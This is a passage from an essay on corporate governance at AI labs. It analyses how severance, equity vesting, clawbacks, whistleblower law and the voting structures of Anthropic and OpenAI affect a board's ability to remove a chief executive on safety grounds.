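The rulings also protect shareholders' right to elect directors, and a court would have to decide whether that protection covers a trust. Anthropic's trust has a good argument that it does, because it elects directors through a special class of stock. But even if the trust won, the ruling might come too late. The Amylin case took seven weeks from the first complaint to the decision and the SandRidge case took two months, while Altman was back at OpenAI five days after the board fired him.

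Share plans can contain the same kind of trigger. Suppose a lab's employees hold $8 billion of unvested shares, all of which vest if most of the directors change. The new directors would take over a lab whose staff had just lost their main financial reason to stay. The old board could present the trigger as a benefit for employees, but it would also strongly discourage replacing that board. A double trigger, under which an employee's shares vest early only if the new board dismisses her without cause, would protect employees without discouraging the board's replacement.

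### What carries over from takeovers

In a takeover, the parachute is usually a small part of what the chief executive gains. Chief executives in the study by Hartzell and colleagues gained an average of nearly $5 million on their own shares and options and about $1.5 million from parachutes. A leader removed over safety would not get that gain on her shares, so a parachute of the usual size would do much less to persuade her to accept removal.

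The lab would also have to pay for a golden parachute triggered by a removal on safety grounds. In a takeover, the buyer bears at least some of the cost, which may be one reason shareholders tolerate golden parachutes. A safety board would have to defend the payment to investors who were probably already angry about losing a successful leader.

Fich and colleagues found that parachutes covered considerably less of the lost pay when the chief executive was a founder. A founder as rich as Dario Amodei might also care little about either the parachute or the lost pay, so the findings fit hired chief executives better than founders.

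AI lab leaders also have different prospects after leaving. Only about a sixth of the chief executives followed by Hartzell and colleagues took executive jobs at other companies, and most of those who left retired, moved to nonprofit or government work, or disappeared from public sources. A well-known AI researcher could raise money for a new lab within weeks. That option, like Microsoft's offer to Altman, would make both leaving and fighting removal more attractive.

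Executives respond to money that depends on losing control, especially when it covers a meaningful part of what they lose, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI labs. The evidence also suggests paying leaders only after they have left. In seven of the mergers that Hartzell and colleagues studied, the companies agreed to hand over the top job at a later date, and only one of those handovers happened as planned. If a lab pays its leader now for a promise to step down next year, the leader may not step down as promised.

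### Writing a trigger for a trust or nonprofit

Suppose a lab has seven directors, and a trust can replace four of them. The chief executive has $200 million of unvested shares, and the other staff have $8 billion. The lab owes $10 billion and has $6 billion in cash. Its lawyers might copy a familiar clause into the share plan and the loan agreements:

A change of control occurs if the current directors, together with any later directors they approve, no longer make up a majority of the board. All unvested shares then vest, and lenders may demand repayment.

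The clause looks neutral, but it lets the people whom the trust wants to replace decide whether replacing them is affordable. A lab that wanted to make removal easier could use this wording for the chief executive's contract:

> The company will pay the chief executive $50 million if the board removes her without cause, or she resigns at the board's written request, within 12 months after the trust either replaces a director before that director's term ends or asks the board in writing to replace her. A change of directors alone triggers no payment.

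The charter would also have to bar the company from signing loans or share plans in which a change of directors alone triggers repayment or vesting, because the chief executive's contract can't undo the company's promises to its lenders.

| What happens | Familiar clause | Alternative wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust replaces four directors, and the chief executive stays | $8.2 billion of shares vest, and lenders can demand $10 billion | Nothing |
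| The new board then dismisses her without cause | Nothing more, because her shares have already vested | She gets $50 million |
| The existing board dismisses her at the trust's request | She loses her $200 million of unvested shares | She loses the shares but gets $50 million |
| She resigns in protest at the new directors | She keeps the shares that vested when the board changed | Nothing |
| The board dismisses her for poor results, without the trust's involvement | She loses her unvested shares | The same |

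The usual clause pays the chief executive most if the trust replaces the board and least if the board does what the trust asks. This gives her a strong reason to persuade the directors to refuse, because replacing them would cost the trust far more than it could probably accept. The alternative wording pays her the same amount whether the trust works with the existing directors or replaces them first.

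If the lenders insist on the familiar clause, its definition of approved directors could include anyone "whom the trust elects". This would remove most of the danger, because the trust could then replace all four of its directors without making any debt repayable. The lenders would still be protected against a hostile takeover. They might charge a higher interest rate for the change, but Amylin's lenders waived a stricter clause in return for half a percent of the loan, payable if the board election triggered the clause, and a smaller fee for arranging the waiver.

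If the alternative wording left out "before that director's term ends", a routine replacement of a director would start the 12-month period, and a friendly board could then dismiss the chief executive just so that she collected the payment. Even with those words, the period gives the board a reason to delay a dismissal until the thirteenth month. A longer period would weaken that incentive, but it would also cover more dismissals unrelated to safety.

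The lab also has to decide whether its leader can resign for "good reason" and still receive the payment. If good reason includes any loss of authority, a safety committee that blocked one model release might give her the right to leave with $50 million. The committee would then hesitate to use a power that was supposed to be milder than dismissal. But if she can never resign for good reason, a new board could avoid the payment by leaving her with a title and no work. A reasonable compromise would be to count a permanent loss of her main duties as good reason, but not decisions about particular models.

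Tax rules could make the old board's approval matter again, because the chief executive may owe more tax on the payment if that board did not endorse its replacements. Treasury regulations generally presume a change of control if, within 12 months, directors whom the old board did not endorse take over most of the seats. If her taxable pay had averaged $10 million, a $50 million payment after such a change could cost her an extra $8 million in tax. She would probably not owe that extra tax on the same payment if the existing board dismissed her at the trust's request. The lab could avoid the tax by keeping the payment below three times her average pay, or accept that the payment will be worth less to her if the board is replaced before she is dismissed.

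## Equity vesting, forfeiture and clawback

When a board removes a chief executive, her largest financial loss is often her unvested shares, because under ordinary contracts she forfeits them even if she is removed without cause. Removal on safety grounds therefore carries a financial penalty that she can avoid only by keeping her job.

Suppose a lab grants its chief executive shares worth $400 million that vest monthly over four years, and the board removes her after 18 months. She keeps the $150 million that has vested and forfeits the other $250 million. The amount she stands to forfeit is largest just after the grant and falls by about $8 million for each month she stays. If the lab keeps making new grants, as Anthropic did for its founders, she always has unvested shares to lose.

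If the same shares vested once a year, removal one month before her second anniversary would cost her $300 million, and removal one month after it would cost her $200 million. That difference would give her a reason to stall an inquiry and the board a reason to wait. Start-ups usually create a similar cliff by vesting no shares in the first year of a four-year schedule, although OpenAI has dropped its own, as Walker notes in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Monthly vesting avoids the problem at almost no cost.

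### How strongly unvested shares hold people

The best evidence comes from a change in US accounting rules. In the mid-2000s, a new standard, FAS 123-R, was about to reduce the reported income of companies with unvested options, so hundreds of them let the options vest immediately. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 723 companies that did this. Their chief executives could now keep 33% more options if they left, and their voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21%.

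The date of the change depended on when each company's financial year ended, which had little to do with whether its chief executive wanted to leave, so the early vesting probably caused most of the increase. The sums were small by the standards of AI labs. In an earlier draft with a slightly different sample, Jochem and colleagues valued the extra equity at $1.5 million per chief executive.

Ordinary employees also respond to vesting dates, but mostly by changing when they leave. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that option holders were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date, and that the options delayed their departures by three to five months.

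Both studies are about people who wanted to leave but stayed for the money. Neither shows that an executive will fight a board to protect unvested shares, though the executive would lose the same amount by quitting as by being removed. They also provide little evidence about founders as rich as Dario Amodei.

### What each rule pays

A lab can let a leader keep some or all of her unvested shares after a safety removal. The table applies the main options to the $250 million in the earlier worked example. If she fights and wins, she keeps her job and eventually earns the full $250 million. The fourth column uses the example's other inputs: even odds of winning, private benefits of control worth $300 million, outside prospects worth $100 million whether she leaves quietly or loses, and a fight that costs her $20 million.

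| Rule for the unvested shares ($ million) | She leaves quietly | She fights and loses | Her gain from fighting | What the rule rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She forfeits them all | 0 | 0 | 205 | Clinging to the job |
| The next 12 months' shares vest at once | 100 | 100 | 155 | Clinging to the job, but less |
| They all vest at once | 250 | 250 | 80 | Being removed rather than resigning |
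| They all vest at once, but she can't sell for two years | 250, if the price holds | 250, if the price holds | 80 | A high share price under her successor |
| They keep vesting on the original dates | 250, if the price holds | 250, if the price holds | 80 | A high share price under her successor |
| Good leavers keep them all, bad leavers lose them all | 250 or 0 | 250 or 0 | 80 or 205 | Winning the argument over cause |
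| They keep vesting unless she fights | 250 | 0 | −45 | Leaving quietly |

Letting the leader keep all her shares whether or not she fights removal costs the lab $250 million, and she is still $80 million better off fighting because she values being in charge. If she keeps the shares only by not fighting, she is better off leaving, and $205 million of them would be enough. If her odds of winning were 10%, $25 million would be enough, or three months' worth of shares.

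But if her private benefits were worth $3 billion, fighting would still be worth $1.3 billion more to her than leaving quietly with all her shares.

The lab also has to say what counts as fighting. It could stop the shares if she recruits colleagues for a rival, lobbies investors to reverse the decision, or withholds records her successor needs. Rijo reports that Anthropic already uses a related condition for a class of employee voting stock, which holders lose if they join a competitor. Warning a regulator about a danger should not count as fighting, and neither should a legal challenge to the board's vote.

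### Vesting the shares early

Full acceleration immediately gives the leader shares that would otherwise have taken her 30 months to earn. A leader who wants to start her own lab would get nothing by resigning but $250 million by provoking the board into removing her, perhaps by ignoring its safety committee. Partial acceleration makes this less attractive but leaves more of the fine in place, so the lab has to decide which problem matters more. Under either kind, the lab can no longer withhold the accelerated shares if she starts recruiting its researchers.

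Accelerated vesting does the most harm while the leader is still in charge. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied the same accounting change and found that chief executives whose options vested early cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and then sold more of their shares. A lab should therefore not vest a leader's shares when the board opens an inquiry into her conduct. She might still run the lab for months, with more reason to rush out a profitable model and less to fund long-term research.

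When shares vest on results rather than dates, the contract has to name a sum or a formula in advance. Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX, for example, depend partly on a colony on Mars, according to Gerut, so nobody could work out what fraction he had earned after 18 months.

### Continued vesting and holding periods

Under continued vesting, the removed leader receives her shares on the original dates as if she still worked at the lab. The lab can withhold the remaining shares if she breaks the terms of her departure, so she has a reason to cooperate for the full 30 months. After a year, though, she has only $150 million left to lose, and a rival that wants to hire her could offer to replace it.

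A holding period also ties her wealth to the lab's results after she leaves, because she owns the shares but can't sell them yet. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, was in a similar position. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 of shares he could not sell until OpenAI had gone public and a further lock-up period had ended. He still said publicly that the leading labs were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell when they could. One researcher is thin evidence, but he was free to criticise the company even though doing so might have cost him money.

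A holding period causes a problem in a safety removal because share prices measure commercial success. Suppose the successor withdraws a dangerous model and the shares fall by 20%. If the removed leader has to hold her whole $400 million grant, she loses $80 million because the successor did what the board wanted. This gives her a strong reason to tell investors that the new management is ruining the company.

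The lab could instead convert the removed leader's unvested shares into cash at their average price over the month before the removal, and pay it out on the original vesting dates. Her payout would then be the same whether her successor was reckless or careful. She would also lose her financial reason to help the lab prosper, but a board acting on safety grounds can probably accept that.

### Good leavers, bad leavers and cause

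Many share plans divide departing executives into good leavers, who keep some or all of their unvested shares, and bad leavers, who lose them. Some plans also take a bad leaver's vested shares, so the executive could lose the whole $400 million. Death and illness usually make someone a good leaver, and dismissal for cause makes someone a bad one, but a removal on safety grounds could be classed as either.

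If cause covers only fraud, felonies and wilful breach of duty, a leader who kept alarming test results from the board might keep everything, because the directors could not quickly prove that she meant to deceive them. If cause includes any conduct that the directors consider unsafe, they can take $250 million from her based only on their opinion. Her gain from fighting removal, as shown in the table, would then rise from $80 million to $205 million. A board that cared mainly about growth could also use a clause this broad to threaten a leader who wanted to slow down.

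A narrower definition of cause would work better. It could include hiding safety results from the board, falsifying a report to the board, or releasing a model that the safety committee had halted. It should exclude taking a risk that the directors knew about and allowed, since they share the blame.

Even with a good list of causes, a $250 million penalty could not safely rest on unchecked accounts like those in Sutskever's memo. The lab can separate removal from forfeiture by letting the board remove the leader immediately while an arbitrator takes several months to decide whether she had given cause. The disputed shares would stay frozen until then. The board could therefore act without first proving misconduct, and if the arbitrator found no cause, the leader would keep her shares without having to win her job back.

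### Does deferring pay make leaders more careful?

After the 2008 financial crisis, European regulators required banks to defer part of the pay of staff whose decisions could endanger the bank. The deferral had to last at least three years, and in some cases banks had to be able to claw the pay back for seven. The rules covered 1,641 people at Barclays alone, according to a presentation by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019).

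Deferral delays a manager's pay until the results of her decisions are clearer, whereas a clawback recovers pay she has already received. Both are meant to make her take more care, because a hidden risk can still cost her money when it surfaces. In the model in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), moderate deferral reliably makes managers work harder at controlling risk only if they have good enough prospects elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information about the risk arrives. Very strict deferral always reduces that effort in the model.

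In a simplified example, a manager values a dollar paid in three years at 80 cents today, and a rival bank would pay her $8 million now. To keep her, her own bank has to promise $10 million in three years, which she loses if her risks go wrong before then. Deferral therefore puts more money at stake. But if no rival wants her, the bank can respond to a deferral rule by cutting her bonus and accepting less care from her. If the deferral is very long, rewarding care becomes so expensive that the bank does this even when a rival wants her.

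AI lab leaders have excellent outside prospects, so moderate deferral should suit them better than it suits many bankers. The bank in the model has to obey a regulator who wants more caution than its shareholders do, whereas a lab's board that itself wants caution could defer pay for longer and raise the amount to compensate. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how people actually behaved. Ladika and Sautner's study is closer to a test, but it shows that earlier vesting led to lower investment, which doesn't establish that longer deferral would reduce danger.

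The trigger for a clawback matters at least as much as the length of the clawback period. A leader who must return her shares after any incident within seven years has a reason to hide a flaw she discovers in year two. As with severance, the penalty should therefore depend on whether she concealed a danger she knew about.

Collecting a clawback is also difficult, because by year five the leader may have spent the money, moved it abroad or given it away. Anthropic's founders, for example, have pledged to give away most of theirs. A lab that wants a credible penalty should keep some of the shares itself until the risk has passed.

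### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (Vox, quoted in Willison, 2024).

Getahun put typical employee pay at a $300,000 salary plus about $500,000 a year in equity (*Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Someone with three years of vested grants would have been risking about $1.5 million, or more if the equity had risen in value.

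Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *OpenAI Fallout* that OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign its exit agreement, although their original contracts allowed 60. It extended the deadline when they objected. When people challenged the threat to cancel their equity, the company warned instead that it could exclude them from future share sales, which were the main way to turn shares into cash because OpenAI was privately held. Everyone seems to have signed until Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in spring 2024, refused and the terms became public.

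Altman confirmed that the provision existed, said OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". But Gizmodo reported, citing documents Vox obtained, that Altman had signed some of the papers containing the clawback provisions. On 23 May, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and released former staff from their promise not to criticise the company, unless that promise was mutual.

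OpenAI may never have taken anyone's shares, but the threat of losing them could still have kept former employees silent. Mowshowitz argues that Altman's dismissal in 2023 might have lasted if former employees had been free to describe his conduct. Willing witnesses would probably have helped the directors. But the directors had examples of their own and published none, and testimony from former colleagues would not have rescued the employees' share sale. The former employees' silence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the removal failed.

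### Paying for a handover without buying silence

OpenAI's terms and the conditional vesting in the table both make a departing person's shares depend on how she behaves. One difference is that the lab in the example would be offering the leader $250 million that she would otherwise forfeit, while OpenAI threatened to take what people had already earned. The equivalent in the example is the $150 million that the leader keeps under any ordinary contract.

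The more important difference is that a promise never to criticise the lab may deprive the public of the clearest warning anyone could give about it, while a promise not to recruit colleagues for six months leaves the public no worse informed about the lab's AI. The removed leader might even have been right, because directors could call her removal a safety decision when they actually removed her for refusing to release a model they wanted to sell.

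A lab can reasonably pay a removed leader to accept a short ban on recruiting, help with the transition and promise not to organise investors against her removal. It should not pay for her silence about risk, and the contract should say so explicitly. Confidential details, such as a security weakness that attackers could use, are harder to handle. The contract could let her tell regulators and the body that removed her everything, and state her concerns publicly without the technical details.

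### Legal limits on silence

Federal securities rules bar companies from using agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's ban on criticism contained no exemption for such reports, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had requested permission to talk to federal authorities. These rules help if a lab has misled investors about safety, but they offer much less to someone who knows of a danger that the lab has not lied to investors about.

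California's general whistleblower law has a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. But building a dangerous model may not break any law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) narrows that gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The ban covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to deal with the danger. An employee who sues successfully can also recover legal fees, according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

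Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers, update them monthly on any investigation, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. This could help a board that suspects its chief executive of withholding information, since the directors no longer depend on her to pass on what the safety staff have found.

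The law protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it is unclear whether a chief executive qualifies, or would still qualify after leaving. It also does not cover warnings to journalists or the public. A lab that wants its former leader to be free to give those warnings has to say so in her contract.

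## Voting control and the right to remove

Severance and vesting terms can persuade a leader to go only if she thinks she might lose a fight over her removal. If she controls the vote on it, her chance of winning, q in the acceptance condition, is 100%. In the earlier example, she would want $680 million to leave quietly, or almost $3.4 billion if she valued being in charge at $3 billion.

Making a leader's shares conditional on leaving without a fight doesn't solve this. Under one of the vesting rules above, a removed leader keeps $250 million of shares unless she fights, which made leaving the better choice when her odds of winning were even. Fighting becomes the better choice if she thinks her chance of winning is above 60%, or above about 9% if being in charge is worth $3 billion to her.

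Elon Musk holds about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, so a removal package there would be useless without his consent. Contract terms can matter more at a lab like Anthropic, whose leader shares control with other people.

### Founder votes on the stock market

Companies with more than one class of voting shares usually give the extra votes to their founders. Of the companies that went public in the US in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Big investors have opposed these structures for years but keep buying the shares.

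Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

This is weak evidence that founder control makes companies better. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes and still attract investors, so their companies might have done well under any voting rules. The returns also don't measure safety. A leader who ignored the board's warnings about a profitable model might make shareholders richer for years.

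### Who holds Anthropic's votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
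| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the trust fills the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Before the listing, investors with preferred shares chose one of the three directors the trust did not elect (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The founders hold a majority of the general vote and now decide all three seats, so going public gave them control of a seat that had belonged to investors.

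Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore need the support of two of the other five. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a candidate, so does 60% of the founders' share. Public shareholders therefore effectively decide the three seats when the founders are divided, but have no real influence over them otherwise.

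The founders' voting power does not depend on their wealth. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic as it prepared to list, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Issuing more stock can't dilute the Class F share, and Lichtenberg calculates that the founders would keep it even after giving away 98% of their other shares.

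Giving away the 80% he has pledged would weaken one of Amodei's financial reasons to avoid a fight over his removal. A 5% fall in Anthropic's share price would then cost him about $200 million rather than $1 billion, but he would have the same say over the founders' votes.

### What it would take to dismiss Dario Amodei

Suppose the trustees decide that Amodei's conduct is making Anthropic's AI unsafe, but all seven founders want him to stay. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would therefore need a majority of the directors to dismiss him.

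In late October 2026, the board had six members and one empty seat. The two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, held the seats outside the trust's control. The trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

If the trust's three directors voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three voted against, the motion would fail. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties except, according to loops, where he had a conflict of interest. That exception would not help the trust much, because the motion would fail even without his tie-breaking vote.

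The other three directors could also stay away and deny the meeting a quorum. If the empty seat counts towards the total, a quorum is four, but the trust has only three directors to send.

The trust would therefore have to fill its empty seat or win over Razavi. It can fill three of its four seats freely. For the fourth, the "designated" seat, the nominating committee can send the trust's choice of director to a staff vote, just as it can with a removal without cause.

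The table shows how the dispute would proceed from different starting points, assuming that everyone attends, Amodei votes, and any staff vote is final.

| Situation | Board vote on dismissal | What the trust can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trust seat is empty, and the trust's other three directors favour dismissal | 3–3, fails | Fill the seat |
| The same, but Razavi also favours dismissal | 4–2, passes | Nothing more needed |
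| All four trust directors favour dismissal | 4–3, passes | Nothing more needed |
| One of the trust's three ordinary directors sides with Amodei | 3–4, fails | Replace that director on its own authority |
| The designated director sides with Amodei | 3–4, fails | Replace that director, if the committee or the staff agree |
| The designated seat is empty, and the staff reject the trust's candidate | 3–3, fails | Propose someone else, or persuade Razavi |

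Not counting the designated seat, the trust and the founders control three seats each. The staff can decide who gets the seventh if the trust and the committee disagree. This supports Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and staff together can overrule the trust, but only if the designated seat is empty or its occupant backs the chief executive.

A designated director already on the board who wants Amodei gone can vote to dismiss him. The trust should therefore fill that seat long before any dispute, with someone willing to dismiss a popular leader. It has been slow to fill vacancies. One of its seats had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned.

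The nominating committee can turn an appointment into a staff election, so its membership matters. Stock exchange rules usually require a listed company's nominating committee to be independent, but Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by a single holder. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board and, according to KSL, uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore lets the chief executive's sister help review the trust's own choice. Requiring her to step aside whenever the dispute concerns her brother would remove this conflict without changing anyone's voting power.

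### After a successful vote

The founders could not reverse the dismissal themselves, but Amodei would keep his seat on the board, and they could re-elect him when his term ended. He would help supervise his successor, and he would need only one of the four directors who had removed him to change sides.

The trust could replace a wavering director quickly unless that director held the designated seat. OpenAI's board lost one of its four votes within three days in 2023, so a majority of one offers little protection. Amodei's contract could require him to leave the board if it dismissed him, but the founders would also have to promise not to vote him back on for, say, two years.

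Amodei is less secure against his co-founders than against the trust. If four of the other five turned against him and his sister, they could use the Class F share to put new directors in the three general seats. Those directors would then need only one trust director's vote for a majority to dismiss him. Musk faces no such risk at SpaceX because he doesn't need anyone else's votes.

### Would the trust use its power?

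The trust has five seats, and in October it had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. They have run large institutions and dealt with difficult evidence, but none of them is best known for work on AI. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

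Before accusing a chief executive of recklessness, the trustees would need to understand test results that his staff had produced. They would be in a much better position if the trust employed its own technical experts and lawyers, whom the company could not dismiss.

Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Zinner reports that they must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment. The founders can't vote out an inconvenient trustee, but the other trustees can decline to renew that trustee's term. Longer, non-renewable terms would make it easier for a trustee to hold an unpopular view.

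The founders helped select the original trustees. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Trustees may hope to work for the company they oversee, which gives them a reason not to upset the people who could hire them. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of the job affected anything he did as a trustee. Barring trustees from joining the company for three years after they leave the trust would have few drawbacks and would make their financial independence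 much more credible.

The trust may also have to rely on dismissal because milder tools are less clearly defined. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of Liddell and Narasimhan, but Frazier saw nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If the committee had an express right to stop a release, the directors could block a single model without risking the company in a fight over its leader.

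### Protection for the mission, or for the founders?

The best argument for Anthropic's structure is that it protects a cautious leader from investors. Anthropic has about $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so its investors and suppliers have a lot to gain from fast growth. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, and both hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. The chip and computing companies that bought $26 billion of stock alongside the offering also hold Class N shares.

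Without the founders' share, public investors would elect three directors. Those directors would need the vote of only one of the trust's directors to dismiss a chief executive who had delayed a profitable model over safety. The founders' share prevents this, and the trust's seats prevent the founders from choosing the whole board. Anthropic also argues in its filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

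That argument is much less convincing when the founders themselves are the danger. Their majority of the general vote doesn't depend on how well they manage safety, and it protects the board seats of the chief executive and his sister. If the founders became reckless, public shareholders who noticed could not outvote them, however many shares they bought.

Anthropic's structure therefore protects better against impatient investors than against a leader who keeps the loyalty of his co-founders and staff. The trust still has a real way to remove him, but it needs to have filled all four seats with independent-minded directors before a dispute begins, which depends on the trustees rather than the charter.

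### OpenAI

Removing Altman takes fewer legal steps. If OpenAI's commercial board refuses to dismiss him, the foundation can replace all of that board's directors, and OpenAI's founders and staff have no equivalent of Anthropic's special votes.

The other shareholders could do little to counter the foundation. If all shares count and the foundation votes its 26% against removing a director, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to favour removal to reach the required two-thirds. Even if they succeeded, the foundation could choose the replacement.

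A bigger obstacle is that the two boards overlap. If the directors who sit on both trust Altman, the foundation's extra power adds little. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also sit on the company's board "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board. Both can judge a safety argument without having approved the commercial plan it threatens, but they still need enough other directors to agree with them. A firmer solution would be to require most of the foundation's directors to have no seat on the commercial board.

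OpenAI has clearer rules than Anthropic for a dispute over a single model, because its 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general lets the safety committee halt a release. The attorney general may also object if OpenAI tries to weaken its promises. Anthropic's arrangements depend mainly on its charter and agreements between the company, its founders and the trust.

### Terms that let founder control end

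A founder's extra votes can expire on a date, when the founder leaves, or when the company buys them back. Anthropic's terms are fairly weak on the first two. Ten years after the listing, the founders can choose whether to give up control, according to 凤凰网. Control ends automatically only after their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave.

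Until then, each departure concentrates power. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, but if only three remain, two can direct it. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, the siblings could control 50.1% of the general vote. A lab could avoid this by reducing the share's votes each time a founder left. At Anthropic, each founder would account for a little over 7% of the vote.

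An expiry date on founders' votes works better if they need other people's permission to extend it. A lab could let the votes lapse after seven years unless most of the other shareholders renewed them. Giving a trust the final say on renewal would be safer, though, because investors might renew the votes of a reckless leader who was making them money.

The most useful term for a safety-motivated removal would suspend the leader's votes when the board dismissed her. An arbitrator could restore them if the board had acted without authority. She could still use her extra votes against a hostile bidder or an impatient investor, but not to keep her job.

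A lab could also buy back a founder's votes. In the worked example, a leader who is certain to win a fight over her removal values it at $780 million, and one with a 10% chance of winning values it at $150 million. Votes that raise her chance from 10% to certainty are therefore worth $630 million to her once the board wants her out. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that a board will ever try to remove her, they are worth about $32 million to her as protection against removal, though she would probably ask for more because they also give her influence over other decisions. A lab that wants the votes should therefore buy them long before a dispute, when she is most confident that she won't need them.

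When founder control ends at Anthropic, power moves mainly to the trust. The board also becomes staggered, with directors in three groups serving three-year terms. Most large US companies have moved the other way this century, towards electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. On a seven-seat board with groups of two, two and three, replacing a majority takes at least two annual elections. That would slow hostile investors, but it would also slow the trust unless it kept its right to remove its directors mid-term.

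### Who can dissolve the guardian?

A body that can remove a reckless leader may itself become reckless or incompetent. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has defended giving investors the power to dissolve a body that guards a company's mission. His main cautionary example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream brand whose independent board could act against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do what they wanted, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". During one dispute, US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever.

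Fried's concern applies to Anthropic's trust. Its trustees have no money in the company, which makes it easier for them to act on safety, but it also means that others would bear the financial loss if they dismissed a good chief executive by mistake.

Investors are especially likely to want to dissolve a guardian just after it has removed a successful leader. If a simple majority of shareholders could do that, they could reverse a safety-motivated removal within weeks. Once founder control ends at Anthropic, ending its trust requires either a vote by 85% of ordinary shareholders or the trust's own decision with the board's approval.

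The founders could come close to blocking such a vote alone. They own roughly 10% of the company, but Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about a third of it in shares that generally don't vote, so the founders have about 15% of the rest. Their voting power would fall if they gave away most of their shares, or if Amazon and Google sold theirs to unaffiliated buyers, because those shares would then generally gain votes.

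An 85% threshold still lets investors end a trust that almost everyone thinks has failed, but a bad trust could survive for years with the support of a modest minority. A lab could set the threshold lower, perhaps at two-thirds, and delay the dissolution for a year after the vote. Investors could then remove an incompetent trust but couldn't use the vote to quickly reinstate a dismissed leader.

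## Staff, investors and rival employers

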